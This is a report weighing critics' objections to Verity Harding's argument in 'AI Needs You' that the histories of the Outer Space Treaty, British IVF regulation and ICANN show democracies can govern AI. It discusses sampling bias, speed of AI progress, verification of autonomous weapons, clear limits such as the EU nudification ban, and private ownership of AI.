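# Criticisms of Verity Harding's use of historical analogies for AI governance

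## What Harding argues from space, IVF and the internet

Verity Harding is a British specialist in technology policy who argues that democracies can govern artificial intelligence because they have governed powerful new technologies before. She makes this case in *AI Needs You* (2024), using the twentieth-century histories of the space race, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the internet. She reasons by historical analogy, inferring that what held for an earlier technology will or could hold for AI because the two are alike in relevant respects. Critics can object to her choice and reading of the cases, to the likeness between those technologies and AI, or to the little weight she gives to catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Reviewers of the book have made some of these objections, while others come from writers on AI who were not responding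 to Harding.

Harding came to AI from politics. In an interview that Marshall wrote up for the software company 1Password in *Who's responsible for AI?*, she described studying history and then advising Nick Clegg when he was Britain's deputy prime minister. She worked for him on a fraught bill to update the security services' powers for the digital age, and concluded that the politicians who regulate technology knew far less about it than the people who build it. She moved to Google, where she ran security policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In April 2016 she became global head of policy at DeepMind, the British AI laboratory that Google had bought. In *Beware the Squirrel* (2023), she recalls that this was a month after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. At DeepMind she helped found the policy and ethics team and the Partnership on AI, which brings technology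 companies together with academics and civil society groups. She now directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge.

The book grew out of research at Cambridge. Harding and the economist Diane Coyle held a workshop there in 2019 on what the AI industry could learn from earlier public policy. In *Lessons from history* (2020), Harding announced a year's work on a handful of examples. She named the 1967 treaty on outer space, Britain's regulation of embryo research, the body that coordinates internet names, and Europe's ban on genetically modified crops. The first three became the book's cases.

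Harding starts from the claim that all technology is political. In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, her short summary of *AI Needs You*, she argues that politics and culture decide whose work gets funding and how society receives and regulates the result. She concludes that AI's course is still open and that people with no technical training have a say in it. She takes encouragement from history, because scientists and politicians have worked with the public to guide technological change before and can do so again. The publisher's description of the book lists four aims that she draws from the past: AI should be peaceful in intent, embrace limitations, serve purpose rather than profit, and rest on the trust of society. The aims follow the order of the book's four historical chapters, which cover space, IVF, the internet before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and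 the internet after them.

Harding wants to displace the atomic bomb as a comparison for AI, which she regards as the dominant one. She told the BCG Henderson Institute, in *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, that talking about an arms race helps to create one. In June 2026 her Cambridge project published a collection of essays on that theme, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*.

### The three cases

As Library Journal's review of *AI Needs You* notes, Harding tells each history largely through individuals, including John F. Kennedy, Mary Warnock and Al Gore. She is more interested in the politics than in the engineering.

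The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in October 1957. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, was among the Americans who "strained to see" it pass overhead, according to a passage from his memoirs in Compact's *Artemis Shows Another Tech Is Possible*. The law professor Simon Chesterman, whose review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) discusses Harding's book at length, points out that advances in spaceflight also helped states launch missiles and position spy satellites.

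Governments began signing the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967, less than ten years after Sputnik and before anyone had walked on the Moon. The treaty, which took effect that October, bars nuclear weapons from orbit and national claims to territory in space, and makes the exploration of space "the province of all mankind". Harding gives much of the credit to Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson, who she says balanced national defence against the ideal of international cooperation. She concludes that rival powers can agree on limits in a dangerous decade when their leaders want to. But in the 2020 essay she also grants that national interest always underlies a government's technology strategy, and she wants policymakers to study those interests so that they can use them to encourage cooperation.

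In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and then transfer the embryo to the womb. The method became famous overnight in 1978, when Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England. It also gave researchers human embryos to study, and British law had not settled what they could do with them. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The Warnock Committee's 1984 report proposed that a public authority license both treatment and research, and that nobody experiment on a human embryo more than fourteen days after fertilisation. The limit has a biological rationale, because soon after that point the primitive streak forms, the first visible sign of the body's axis, and the embryo can generally no longer split into twins. Parliament wrote the rule into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, which also created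 the licensing authority.

Harding argues that the limit made embryo research acceptable, because people could trust scientists to work within a boundary that the law enforced. She credits the "careful setting of boundaries and pursuit of consensus", a phrase Chesterman quotes from the book, and praises the British legislation very highly. She also finds this the closest of the three parallels. The biotechnology debates of the 1970s and 1980s were about corporate influence, an unknown future and what it means to be human, and she sees the same fears in the debate about AI.

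Harding's history of the internet covers both good and bad examples of governance. The main good example is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit founded in 1998 that coordinates the names and numerical addresses computers use to find one another. Without this coordination, the same web address could lead to different places for different users. The Clinton administration wanted a framework that would suit its centrist politics and American technical leadership. It gave ICANN the daily work but kept a supervisory role for the US government. That role ended in 2016, when oversight passed to ICANN's international community of companies, engineers, governments and users. Harding admires the outcome, but she equally admires the process, which she describes as "unglamorous efforts by normal people in meeting rooms trying to make things work".

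Harding uses the internet as a warning as well as an example. After 9/11, governments expanded digital surveillance, and in 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how far it had gone in democracies as well as in dictatorships. Meanwhile, companies built their businesses on harvesting personal data. Harding saw this up close, because the disclosures came between her work on the security bill and her job at Google. She concludes that firms are now building AI in "an environment of shattered trust" between citizens and governments and between governments and powerful corporations.

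### The argument in steps

Harding writes history and advocacy, and she does not set her case out as a formal argument. A reconstruction could run as follows.

1. Political choices, as well as technical facts, shape what a technology becomes.
2. Democratic governments, working with scientists and the public, steered spaceflight, IVF and the early internet towards public ends, in at least one case under conditions as dangerous as today's.
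3. AI is like those technologies in the respects that made the steering possible.
4. What helped then, such as political leadership, clear limits and wide participation, would help again.
5. The dangers of AI that most deserve attention are ones that this kind of steering can handle.

Conclusion: democracies can govern AI for the public good, and people who are not technologists should take part in doing so.

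Few people would deny the first premise in a weak form. The second is a historical claim that one can check against the record of each case. The argument depends much more on the third. In the 2020 essay, Harding supports it with a list of similarities between AI and early spaceflight: the possible size of the advance, uncertainty about when and how it will come, fear of what could go wrong, and tension between great powers. These similarities all concern the circumstances in which people encountered the technology, not how it works, who owns it, or how easily an outsider could check what its owners are doing with it. A critic who thinks those matters decide whether a technology can be governed will want much more support for premise 3 before accepting it.

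Harding only implies the fifth premise. She names bias, accountability, security and safety as the realistic worries about AI and doubts that it will cause human extinction, but she does not present this as a step toward her conclusion. The argument still needs something like this premise, because past success with one class of danger supports optimism about another only if the two call for similar remedies.

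Harding concludes that democracies can govern AI, but she doesn't claim that they will. She is urging people to act, and the book's title, *AI Needs You*, suggests that she doesn't think success is assured.

### Three uses of a precedent

How closely a past case must resemble AI for premise 3 to hold depends on what the precedent is used for. This report distinguishes three uses, but Harding does not sort her own cases this way.

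The weakest use of a historical analogy is to show that something is possible because it has happened before. This requires very little similarity between the cases, but it rebuts only the claim that the thing cannot be done. A stronger use is to draw a lesson about what helped. If leadership or a clear limit contributed to success in 1967 or 1990, it may do so again. This is a causal claim, so it needs evidence that the factor made a difference, ideally from cases where the factor was missing or where it was present and the effort failed anyway. The strongest use is to offer a past treaty, committee or other body as a model to copy or adapt for AI. The mechanisms that made the model work must then also work for AI. A treaty between states, for instance, works only if the states control the people who hold the technology.

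Harding uses space mainly to show that global agreement is possible. In 2020 some sceptics in the AI community thought such agreement was out of reach, even on general principles. She replied that the Outer Space Treaty came about in a world "at least as unsafe and complicated" as the present one. She also draws lessons from it about presidents who made room for cooperation and about the value of reaching a short, incomplete agreement early. She does not propose copying the treaty. In an interview for the University of Cambridge, *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* (2023), she said a UN treaty on AI was unlikely and suggested that governments cooperate on narrower things, such as AI for climate science or a refusal of lethal autonomous weapons. The second suggestion resembles the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, so the distinction between learning from the treaty and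 using it as a model is not entirely clear.

In discussing IVF, she relies on the second use and comes closest to the third. Her lesson is that limits build trust, and that a government can arrive at good limits by asking a respected outsider to seek consensus on a divisive question. In the BCG Henderson Institute's summary of her view, Britain's regulation became a gold standard by taking the politics out of the technology. That view could easily lead to a call for a Warnock Committee for AI, followed by a licensing authority. But she stresses the method, and a reader can accept that a patient public inquiry helped in the 1980s without believing that anyone could find an equivalent of the fourteen-day rule for AI.

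Harding draws lessons from both the benefits and the harms of the internet. She takes ICANN as evidence that companies, engineers and governments can run something together, and that a government can guide its creation and later withdraw. Surveillance and the trade in personal data show how quickly trust can be lost. ICANN could also serve as an institutional model, and the Partnership on AI, which Harding helped to found, has a similar mixed membership. Yet when the Cambridge interviewer asked what governments should do next, she said "we don't need lots of new institutions". She preferred to make better use of existing ones, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies whose expert network she had belonged to. The OECD had produced the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which the G20 group of large economies adopted in 2019.

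An objection can defeat one of Harding's uses of these analogies without defeating the others. Showing that AI could never have its own Outer Space Treaty would do little to weaken her argument, because she already thinks such a treaty is unlikely. Her argument would be weakened more by evidence that presidential leadership had little to do with the original treaty, or that the fourteen-day rule was not what won the public's trust.

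### What Harding concedes

In her 2020 essay, Harding grants that the Outer Space Treaty, her best-known example, will probably not last as a framework for the future. Its drafters did not foresee that spaceflight would become much cheaper, or that private companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin could afford it. The treaty does not help with space debris, American plans for a Space Force or British preparations for satellite warfare. Harding still defends it, calling its narrowness "a feature and not a flaw". She argues that negotiators would have agreed on nothing if they had waited until they could predict every later problem, whereas by the time of the Moon landing the world had a foundation to build on.

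That is a reasonable defence of the treaty as a first step, but a weaker defence of the analogy, because the drafters overlooked rich private companies, and such companies build most of the leading AI systems.

She also concedes that one cannot simply superimpose the past on the present, and that we can learn from the differences between cases. The differences she lists include the characteristics of the technology, the business models around it and the nature of the scientific community that makes it, which cover much of what her critics later raised. She does not treat AI as a minor matter because earlier societies coped with other inventions. In the 1Password interview, she insisted that doubting that AI will cause human extinction does not lessen the need to pay attention to its power.

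Harding argues that leadership, humility and trust helped in the past, but she is mostly pessimistic about finding them now. Chesterman quotes her admission, based on her own experience of the technology industry, that it is short of humility and willingness to compromise. She also finds "neither the political will nor capacity" to direct AI for the benefit of people worldwide. Even so, in a closing passage headed "The Red, White, and Blue Elephant in the Room", she argues that the United States has another chance to lead, half a century after the treaty. When the singer Bono was seeking American money to fight AIDS in Africa, the investor Warren Buffett advised him to appeal to America's greatness rather than its conscience, and Harding borrows that advice.

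## Whether the three histories support her lesson

Harding's second premise is that democratic governments steered spaceflight, IVF and the early internet towards public ends. Reviewers object to her choice of histories and to the conclusions she draws from them, but they have hardly disputed her facts. Chesterman makes the fullest criticism in *Silicon Sovereigns*, which he circulated as a working paper in May 2025 and published in the *American Journal of International Law* in January 2026. He is partly sympathetic, calling the book "an urgent challenge to the passivity" with which many people and governments watch AI develop, and he likes it best when Harding argues that innovators should not settle the future alone.

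### A sample of successes

Harding starts at the Second World War, a cut-off that Chesterman calls "somewhat arbitrary", and focuses mostly on the United States and Britain. He adds that the "you" of her title often means citizens of Western democracies. Her cases are mostly successes, which limits what anyone can infer from them.

Suppose someone wants to know whether new restaurants last, and visits three that have been open for thirty years. They learn that a restaurant can last that long, but not how likely that is, because the three could be survivors of four openings or of three hundred. They also learn little about what keeps a restaurant open. Even if all three owners work late every night, the owners who went bankrupt may have worked late too.

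Harding's cases have the same strengths and weaknesses. One real success proves that success is possible, however she chose it, so the objection does not weaken that claim. But three successes cannot show how often democracies manage a new technology well. They are also weak evidence that leadership or clear limits made the difference, since efforts that failed may have had both.

The Irish Tech News reviewer cites global warming as a failure, because people have had repeated warnings and have still not acted in their own interest, and asks why anyone should expect better with AI. This doesn't refute Harding, since one failure is as weak a guide to the odds as one success. But it does leave her to explain what space policy had that climate policy lacked, given that climate policy has had scientific warnings, summits and mass movements.

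Chesterman's essay describes two more failures, though he does not use them against Harding. He also reviews a book by the historian Waqar Zaidi about attempts between 1920 and 1950 to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. In the 1930s *The Economist* called the case for internationalising aviation "overwhelming", and during the Second World War lawyers and diplomats discussed an international air force in detail. The founders of the United Nations settled for a Charter under which member states were to negotiate "as soon as possible" agreements to lend it national forces, and no state has ever concluded one. Plans for international control of nuclear weapons also failed, leaving only more modest oversight of civil aviation and atomic energy. Harding's starting date excludes much of the aviation story, but the nuclear plans fall within her period.

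Chesterman would have preferred Harding to use the limits on weapons of mass destruction, which have mostly stayed unused and in the hands of states, and public utilities such as water, sanitation and the electricity grid. These may be better examples of control and of shared benefit, but they have the same problem because they are successes too. The first would also bring back the comparison with the atomic bomb that Harding wants to displace.

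In 2020 Harding planned to compare technologies that the public had "received very differently". Her list included Europe's ban on genetically modified crops, the only case on it without a chapter in the finished book. That case would have made a useful contrast with IVF, which the British public came to accept.

A defender can answer that historians can show a decision mattered without a large sample, by studying a single case closely and asking what else could have happened. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, praises Harding for this in a March 2024 Goodreads review, saying her histories give a sense of the "different, and worse, possibilities" that people's choices averted. This is a good defense of her claims about the past. But Furman also finds a good deal of contingency in these stories, and the more an outcome depended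 on particular people at a particular moment, the harder it is to repeat.

### Leaders and citizens

Harding wants "a myriad of citizens" to help shape AI, but Chesterman finds that her histories are largely about a few powerful people, with a strong thread of the "great man of history". In the space story, three American presidents are responsible for the success. The compromise on IVF owes much to the personal qualities of Warnock and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. Al Gore, then a senator, has the pivotal role in the story of the early internet.

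Harding emphasised leaders from the start of her research. The first conclusion she announced in 2020 was that strong political leadership made the difference. She credited Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing with galvanising space policy, and she thought "the guiding hand of government" had been necessary for both embryo research and internet names.

Fernandez Rysavy (2025), in *Review of AI Needs You*, reads the book differently, describing the three cases as "multistakeholder collaborations" and recommending them to teachers as examples of inclusive consensus-building "over a top-down approach". The two readings are partly compatible, because a leader can start a process that other people carry through. Thatcher's government appointed the Warnock Committee, which then had to find rules that a divided country could accept. Harding plainly values this second stage, as she calls the book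 "my love letter to the painstaking and generally unglamourous world of policy-making".

The people in the meetings Harding describes were mostly officials, engineers, scientists and others with a recognised stake. IVF is the strongest case for participation and the Outer Space Treaty is the weakest, because states negotiated the treaty and most citizens only watched the space race. Together, the histories support the claim that politicians can steer a technology if they consult widely, but they give much less support to the idea that ordinary citizens did the steering.

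Even the presidents may deserve less credit than Harding gives them. Ruth Aylett, who reviewed the book for the Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper, points out that only two powers, both relatively stable, could reach space in the 1960s. She raises this as a reason to doubt that governments could do the same today. It is also a rival explanation of the treaty, since two parties can reach an agreement more easily than twenty. Harding would need to show that the presidents' choices mattered even with only two parties negotiating.

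Aylett's main complaint is about who counts as the public. She says that Harding's "we" is "very much official society" and that the labour movement, as a means of democratic involvement, gets "zero mentions". That is too strong, since Mike Scialom, in a review carried by Nordot, reports that Harding advises readers to join a union and describes how Amazon treats its workers. But Aylett's point holds for the histories themselves, where unions play no part.

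The omission matters because there is a good case that organised workers changed the course of technology. The third book Chesterman reviews is by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that industrial technology made most people better off partly because workers organised and forced a fairer division of the gains. In the United States of the late nineteenth century, journalists and unions drove a political movement that led to antitrust law and campaign finance reform. Chesterman hears "clear echoes of Harding" in this, but he thinks Acemoglu and Johnson want something "more organized and strategic". Their history would suit her title better than the space race does, because people outside government made the government act. A defender of Harding could use it to strengthen her conclusion, but would have to admit that her own three cases are not the best evidence for it.

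### What happened afterwards

Chesterman calls space, IVF and the internet "curious examples" for a book about public participation, given how each turned out. Private interests now drive space exploration, and Elon Musk, a leading figure in AI, dominates the American space programme. Reproductive rights are among the most divisive issues in American politics. The internet's openness encouraged innovation, but it also helped people spread tools for surveillance, making money from attention and replacing workers.

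The best reply on space is that the treaty was mainly about weapons and territory. Aylett counts its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit as a success so far, and a private company can launch as many rockets as it likes without breaking the treaty. But Harding has claimed more for the treaty. In 2020 she called it revolutionary to have declared that space belonged to the world "and not to any one nation or company", though she conceded that its drafters had not foreseen private spaceflight. Musk's position makes this larger claim hard to defend, because the treaty has not kept access to space in public hands.

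The objection is much weaker on IVF, because Harding's example is British. Aylett writes that Warnock won agreement on the fourteen-day rule in the middle of the culture wars of the 1980s, and that IVF then stopped being a political target in Britain. In the United States, she says, Republicans were trying to ban it. This contrast helps Harding, because both countries are rich democracies and IVF caused less conflict in the one that held a public inquiry and passed a comprehensive law. The two countries differ in many other ways, including their politics of religion and abortion, so the contrast cannot prove that the inquiry was the cause. Still, Harding's set of successes otherwise lacks this sort of comparison. Chesterman thinks she overstates the achievement when she calls the British law "the most innovative and world-leading scientific regulation of the century".

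Harding anticipates much of the objection about the internet by treating the years after 9/11 as a warning. She can also fairly say that ICANN is not to blame, since it has no power over what companies do with personal data.

Chesterman traces the internet's later harms to the same openness that made it free and inventive early on. If he is right, Harding can't simply take the 1990s as a good example and the years after 2001 as a warning, because the earlier choices helped to produce the later harms. Acemoglu and Johnson argue something similar about computing as a whole. Its early decades were so decentralised that an observer might have expected it to strengthen workers against big business, but they conclude that it became "the graveyard of shared prosperity". Anyone judging internet governance when ICANN opened in 1998 would probably have been too favourable. The treaty and the fourteen-day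 rule have stood for decades, which makes them safer examples, at least for the narrow things they were meant to do.

### Who would act on the lesson now

Even if political leadership worked in the past, someone has to supply it now. Harding admits that the United States lacks the will and the capacity, and Chesterman thinks Donald Trump's second term has made matters worse. He notes that Trump gave technology executives a more prominent place than his own cabinet at the inauguration and soon revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Chesterman had considered "thin gruel". International efforts weakened too. The summit series began at Bletchley Park in 2023 with a focus on AI safety. The February 2025 meeting in Paris was called the "AI Action Summit", and Chesterman writes that it sometimes resembled a trade fair.

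The journalist Sue Halpern had reached a similar view before Trump returned to office. In *The Coming Tech Autocracy* (2024), an essay for The New York Review of Books, she calls Harding's book "eminently readable" but "perhaps a bit too hopefully" argued. She thinks a functional government might create an AI regulator or pass a comprehensive law, but that the United States lacks such a government. Her reasons go beyond any one president. More than 120 AI bills were before Congress, and she expected most to go nowhere. An organisation backed by technology billionaires was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had also removed much of federal agencies' freedom to interpret the laws they apply, so even a new AI agency might have struggled to act.

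Halpern also cites two polls by the research firm Ipsos. They found that more than 70 per cent of Americans wanted standards to test the safety of AI, and that 83 per cent did not trust the companies to develop it responsibly. Both views were common among Republicans and Democrats. If so many people already agree, Harding's call for more of them to speak up may not change much, because they lack a way to turn opinion into law. Chesterman describes the same gap when he says that users have an interest in governing AI but no leverage, and that the companies with leverage have no interest in restraining themselves.

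Harding's best reply is that the United States is not the only democracy. Her 2020 essay complained that commentators reduced the politics of AI to America and China and neglected Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the countries of Africa. Halpern's own essay gives the example of the European Union, which passed its AI Act in 2024 after three years of work, although technology companies had spent more than 100 million euros in a single year lobbying to make the rules voluntary. So democratic governments can still legislate against the wishes of a powerful industry. It is less clear that the law can steer the technology, especially when so many of the leading companies are American. Harding seems to accept this, since she still looks to the United States to lead.

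Scialom doubts that Harding has given anyone much to act on. He finds no "meaningful suggestions" for government oversight in the book, only advice to write to elected representatives, speak to school officials and join a union. He also thinks she undercuts her own best idea, that governments could make quick progress by cracking down on AI surveillance, when she later observes that such surveillance is legal in most places and that governments and private clients want it. Scialom concludes that there is no prospect of a swift crackdown. This doesn't follow, because a legal practice that is in demand is exactly the kind a new law would have to address, and embryo research in Britain was also legal and in demand before 1990. His criticism of the lack of detail is stronger. Harding does suggest that ICANN might be a model for governing AI internationally, but Halpern considers this as aspirational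 as the other proposals she reviews.

Furman thinks the lack of detail is deliberate. He says Harding is committed to a process rather than a specific policy, in which government and business both have a role and ethics guides them. He also credits her with setting out the limitations of each history as well as its relevance. Furman wrote an endorsement for Princeton University Press, her publisher, so he is not a detached reviewer. But his description fits what she says she is doing, and it would be unfair to fault her for not drafting a bill. His description does not answer Halpern, though, because a process of this kind needs a government willing to start it and a legislature that will act on the result, both of which Warnock had.

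## Whether AI is enough like space, IVF or the internet

Harding's lessons carry over to AI only if it resembles the earlier technologies in the ways that made them governable. Reviewers and other writers on AI give reasons to doubt that it does: AI is fast, easy to copy and hide, hard to define, and privately owned.

### Speed

In *Book Review*, an article for Exeter Cathedral, Mike Williams agrees with Harding that people and governments should set boundaries for AI, but he finds her examples "unconvincing". One of his reasons is how long Britain took to regulate IVF. The Warnock Committee spent two years on its report, and Parliament took another six to pass a law.

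The evaluator METR tracks AI progress by "time horizon", the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In a November 2026 report on AI's growing ability to do AI research, METR found that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

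If that pace held for the two years Warnock needed, the horizon would double nearly seven times (24 ÷ 3.6) and grow about a hundredfold. METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, so a committee appointed now would be reporting on models that could handle tasks of some 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Over the eight years from Warnock's appointment to the Act, the same calculation gives growth of about a hundred-million-fold. Nobody should take that as a forecast, which is a good reason to be careful with the two-year figure as well.

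The calculation also measures the length of tasks, not harm. A model that can complete tasks a hundred times as long is not a hundred times as dangerous, and it may raise no new question about whether the police should scan faces in the street. Rules about how AI is used can outlast the models that prompted them. The fourteen-day rule has lasted partly because it limits the age of the embryo, whatever method researchers use to study it.

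But for decades the rule forbade something that nobody could yet do, since embryologists did not come close to keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for fourteen days until 2016. AI legislators have not had that lead time. The European Commission began to explore regulating AI in the spring of 2021, as Halpern recounts in The New York Review of Books, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about halfway through the three years it took to pass the AI Act.

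In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman describes the general problem, though not as a criticism of Harding. He cites David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that a new technology is easy to control early on, when regulators know too little about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time they know enough, control has become difficult and expensive.

Harding answered this in 2020, before any of her critics wrote, by defending the Outer Space Treaty as a narrow early agreement to build on. But governments may never build on it. As Monocle points out, the treaty still bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but not all military activity in space. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a working group that has until 2028 to recommend ways of preventing an arms race there. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, note that later efforts to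 ban weapons in space had produced only a non-binding UN resolution.

The objection that AI develops too quickly weakens the IVF analogy most. It is a strong argument against copying the British sequence of inquiry, report, long debate and statute, but it does not undermine Harding's lesson that a firm limit can win public trust, provided that someone can set the limit in time.

### Dual use and verification

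AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both civilian and military or harmful uses. The rockets of the 1960s were also dual-use, because they could carry a satellite or a warhead. Dual use alone therefore can't explain why AI should be harder to govern than space.

AI and space technology differ in what it takes to possess them. A space programme needed launch sites, which are hard to conceal, and an industrial base that few countries had. A trained AI model is a set of files. Training a leading model is expensive, but anyone who obtains the files can copy them cheaply and use them in many ways the developer never planned. Chesterman makes a similar point about atomic bombs, which are costly to build and difficult to hide, whereas he expects weaponised AI to be neither.

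More countries are also involved in AI than were in the space race. The main example of a reviewer raising this against Harding is Aylett's remark in the Morning Star that only two stable powers could reach space in the 1960s. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*, which is not a response to her, also calls the original race a "two-player contest". By contrast, a growing number of countries are building up their own AI industries because they fear depending on others, according to a Chatham House paper (2026) on rising investment in defence and dual-use technology.

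Harding likens AI to space in the 1950s and 1960s and describes it as "a blank sheet for global norms". Chesterman calls this an exaggeration and says that neither space nor AI was ever truly blank. For space he cites work on customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states do and accept as binding. His objection corrects Harding's description but doesn't undermine her analogy, since space and AI would still be alike in never having been blank. On AI, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that many existing laws may already apply to it but that the legal landscape is "patchy and confused" (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

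Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are the most direct test of the space analogy. Aylett reports that Harding compares them with the nuclear weapons that the Outer Space Treaty kept out of orbit, and argues that if rivals could agree on a ban at the height of the Cold War, they can again. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that this followed 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

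The decision gives Harding some support, because hostile powers agreed to negotiate over a military technology when relations between them were bad. It was too pessimistic to think such talks could go nowhere. But countries signed a binding space treaty less than ten years after Sputnik, and they have taken longer than that to reach the start of drafting on autonomous weapons.

Two differences between the weapons probably explain some of the delay. Neither superpower had stationed nuclear weapons in orbit by 1967, so each gave up an option rather than existing weapons. Armed forces want autonomous weapons now, and Williams cites the rush to build them as a reason for his doubts about Harding's examples. Compliance is also harder to check for autonomous weapons, because two drones can look identical even if only one waits for a human to approve each strike, and their owner can change the software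 after an inspection. It was also hard to see inside a satellite, but launches were conspicuous and few states could make them.

These differences greatly weaken the case for the treaty as an institutional model for AI weapons, but do much less to weaken it as proof that rivals can agree, which is mostly how Harding uses it. She does not seem to have replied on record about verification.

In June 2026 Harding told WIRED's Joel Khalili (2026), in *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, that she wanted a coalition of "middle powers", and suggested Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK as an example. On this view, the large number of countries involved in AI is partly an opportunity, because smaller countries can combine their strengths instead of following a superpower. Her colleague Turobov (2026) goes further and argues that many separate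 forums are already converging on how to apply AI to shared problems, without demanding the same regulations everywhere.

That could work well for medical AI or food security. It is less promising for weapons, where an agreement achieves little without the states that have the most advanced ones. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees the same limit on Britain's plans for its G20 presidency. He thinks Britain can lead on international guardrails against losing control of AI, but only if the United States and China take part.

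### Clear limits

Chesterman argues that IVF has an unusually clear goal, which is to enable infertile people to have a child. He thinks this made it easier to debate and draw red lines beyond that goal. His objection is to Harding's use of IVF, the case she considers closest to AI.

The problem is more serious because Harding's book, according to Aylett, compares IVF with the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which has no single purpose. The same system can help a pupil with algebra, write software and produce propaganda, so a limit that makes sense for one use may be pointless for the others.

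Early spaceflight also had a clear goal in Kennedy's Moon landing, which Harding thinks spurred governments to act. Yet Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that in June 2026, when she urged policymakers to think of the Space Race instead of an arms race, she also said that AI has no "finish line". She meant that no country can win at AI once and for all, which is a fair point against talk of an arms race. But it also means that part of her explanation for what went right with space doesn't apply to AI, because governments have no equivalent of the Moon landing to work towards.

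What would a fourteen-day rule for AI look like? The original rule was easy to understand because its limit was a number of days, and its basis in biology kept it from looking arbitrary. It also gave something to both sides of a bitter argument by allowing research up to that limit.

One candidate is the European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). It deals with a common and recognisable harm. Halpern cites figures showing that 98 per cent of the deepfakes found online in 2023 were pornographic and 99 per cent of the people in them were women.

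Like the fourteen-day rule, the ban prohibits a specific act and does not depend on predicting how the technology will develop, so better image generators will not make it obsolete. This is good evidence that politicians can draw a clear line for AI when they focus on a particular use.

But Warnock had to bridge a deep disagreement about the moral status of the embryo, whereas hardly anyone argues publicly for a right to make fake nude pictures of strangers. The EU ban therefore needed much less of the patient consensus-building that Harding admires. It is weak evidence of whether her method would work on a question that divides people, such as how far AI should replace human workers.

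Enforcement will be harder too. Embryo research takes place in laboratories that a regulator can license and visit, whereas an anonymous developer can build a nudification app and offer it from abroad. The journalist Madhumita Murgia, whose work Halpern reviews, found that getting such images removed from the internet is nearly impossible. The ban is only days old, so nobody can yet say how well it works.

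The nudification ban also covers a small part of AI, while the fourteen-day rule set the outer limit for a whole field of research. Governing AI this way would require dozens of separate limits, and many concerns cannot be addressed by a simple prohibition. The amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

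Chesterman's objection refutes the idea that a single rule could do for AI what the fourteen-day rule did for embryo research, but not the lesson that clear limits help. Harding does not appear to have answered him on this point, but she could accept most of it, because she uses the IVF story mainly to recommend Warnock's way of working.

### Private ownership

Chesterman thinks the divide between public and private may matter more in AI than those between East and West or North and South. The research behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities. *Silicon Sovereigns* records that by 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone.

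The sums have grown much larger since then. Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese profile of a DeepMind ethicist, reports that four technology companies plan to spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and calls this a larger investment than the Apollo programme. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes one barely controlled race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. Diane Coyle, who worked with Harding on the original workshop, calls the companies' contest a classic oligopoly in an essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026). She thinks people mistake this contest for one between nations.

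This concentration of a technology's development in a few firms or states weakens the space analogy in particular. Kennedy could promise a Moon landing because his government was paying for it. The treaty that Washington and Moscow signed restricted programmes they controlled. Williams concludes that AI will be much harder to regulate than space because companies are driving it. In Chesterman's view, international bodies are also poorly designed for dealing with companies. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, adopted in March 2024, is non-binding and only "encourages" the private sector to obey applicable laws.

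National governments still have power over AI companies, though. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to stop the Pentagon from using its products for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label usually reserved for Chinese or Russian firms, according to Chatham House's *AI wars* (2026). Khalili writes that a few months later the administration effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest model from the market.

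A determined government can still impose its will on a leading AI company, so private ownership is a less decisive difference than it first appears. But in the Pentagon dispute the company was trying to set a limit and the elected government was resisting it, the reverse of Harding's histories. Government control, even in a democracy, therefore does not guarantee the peaceful purposes she wants AI to serve.

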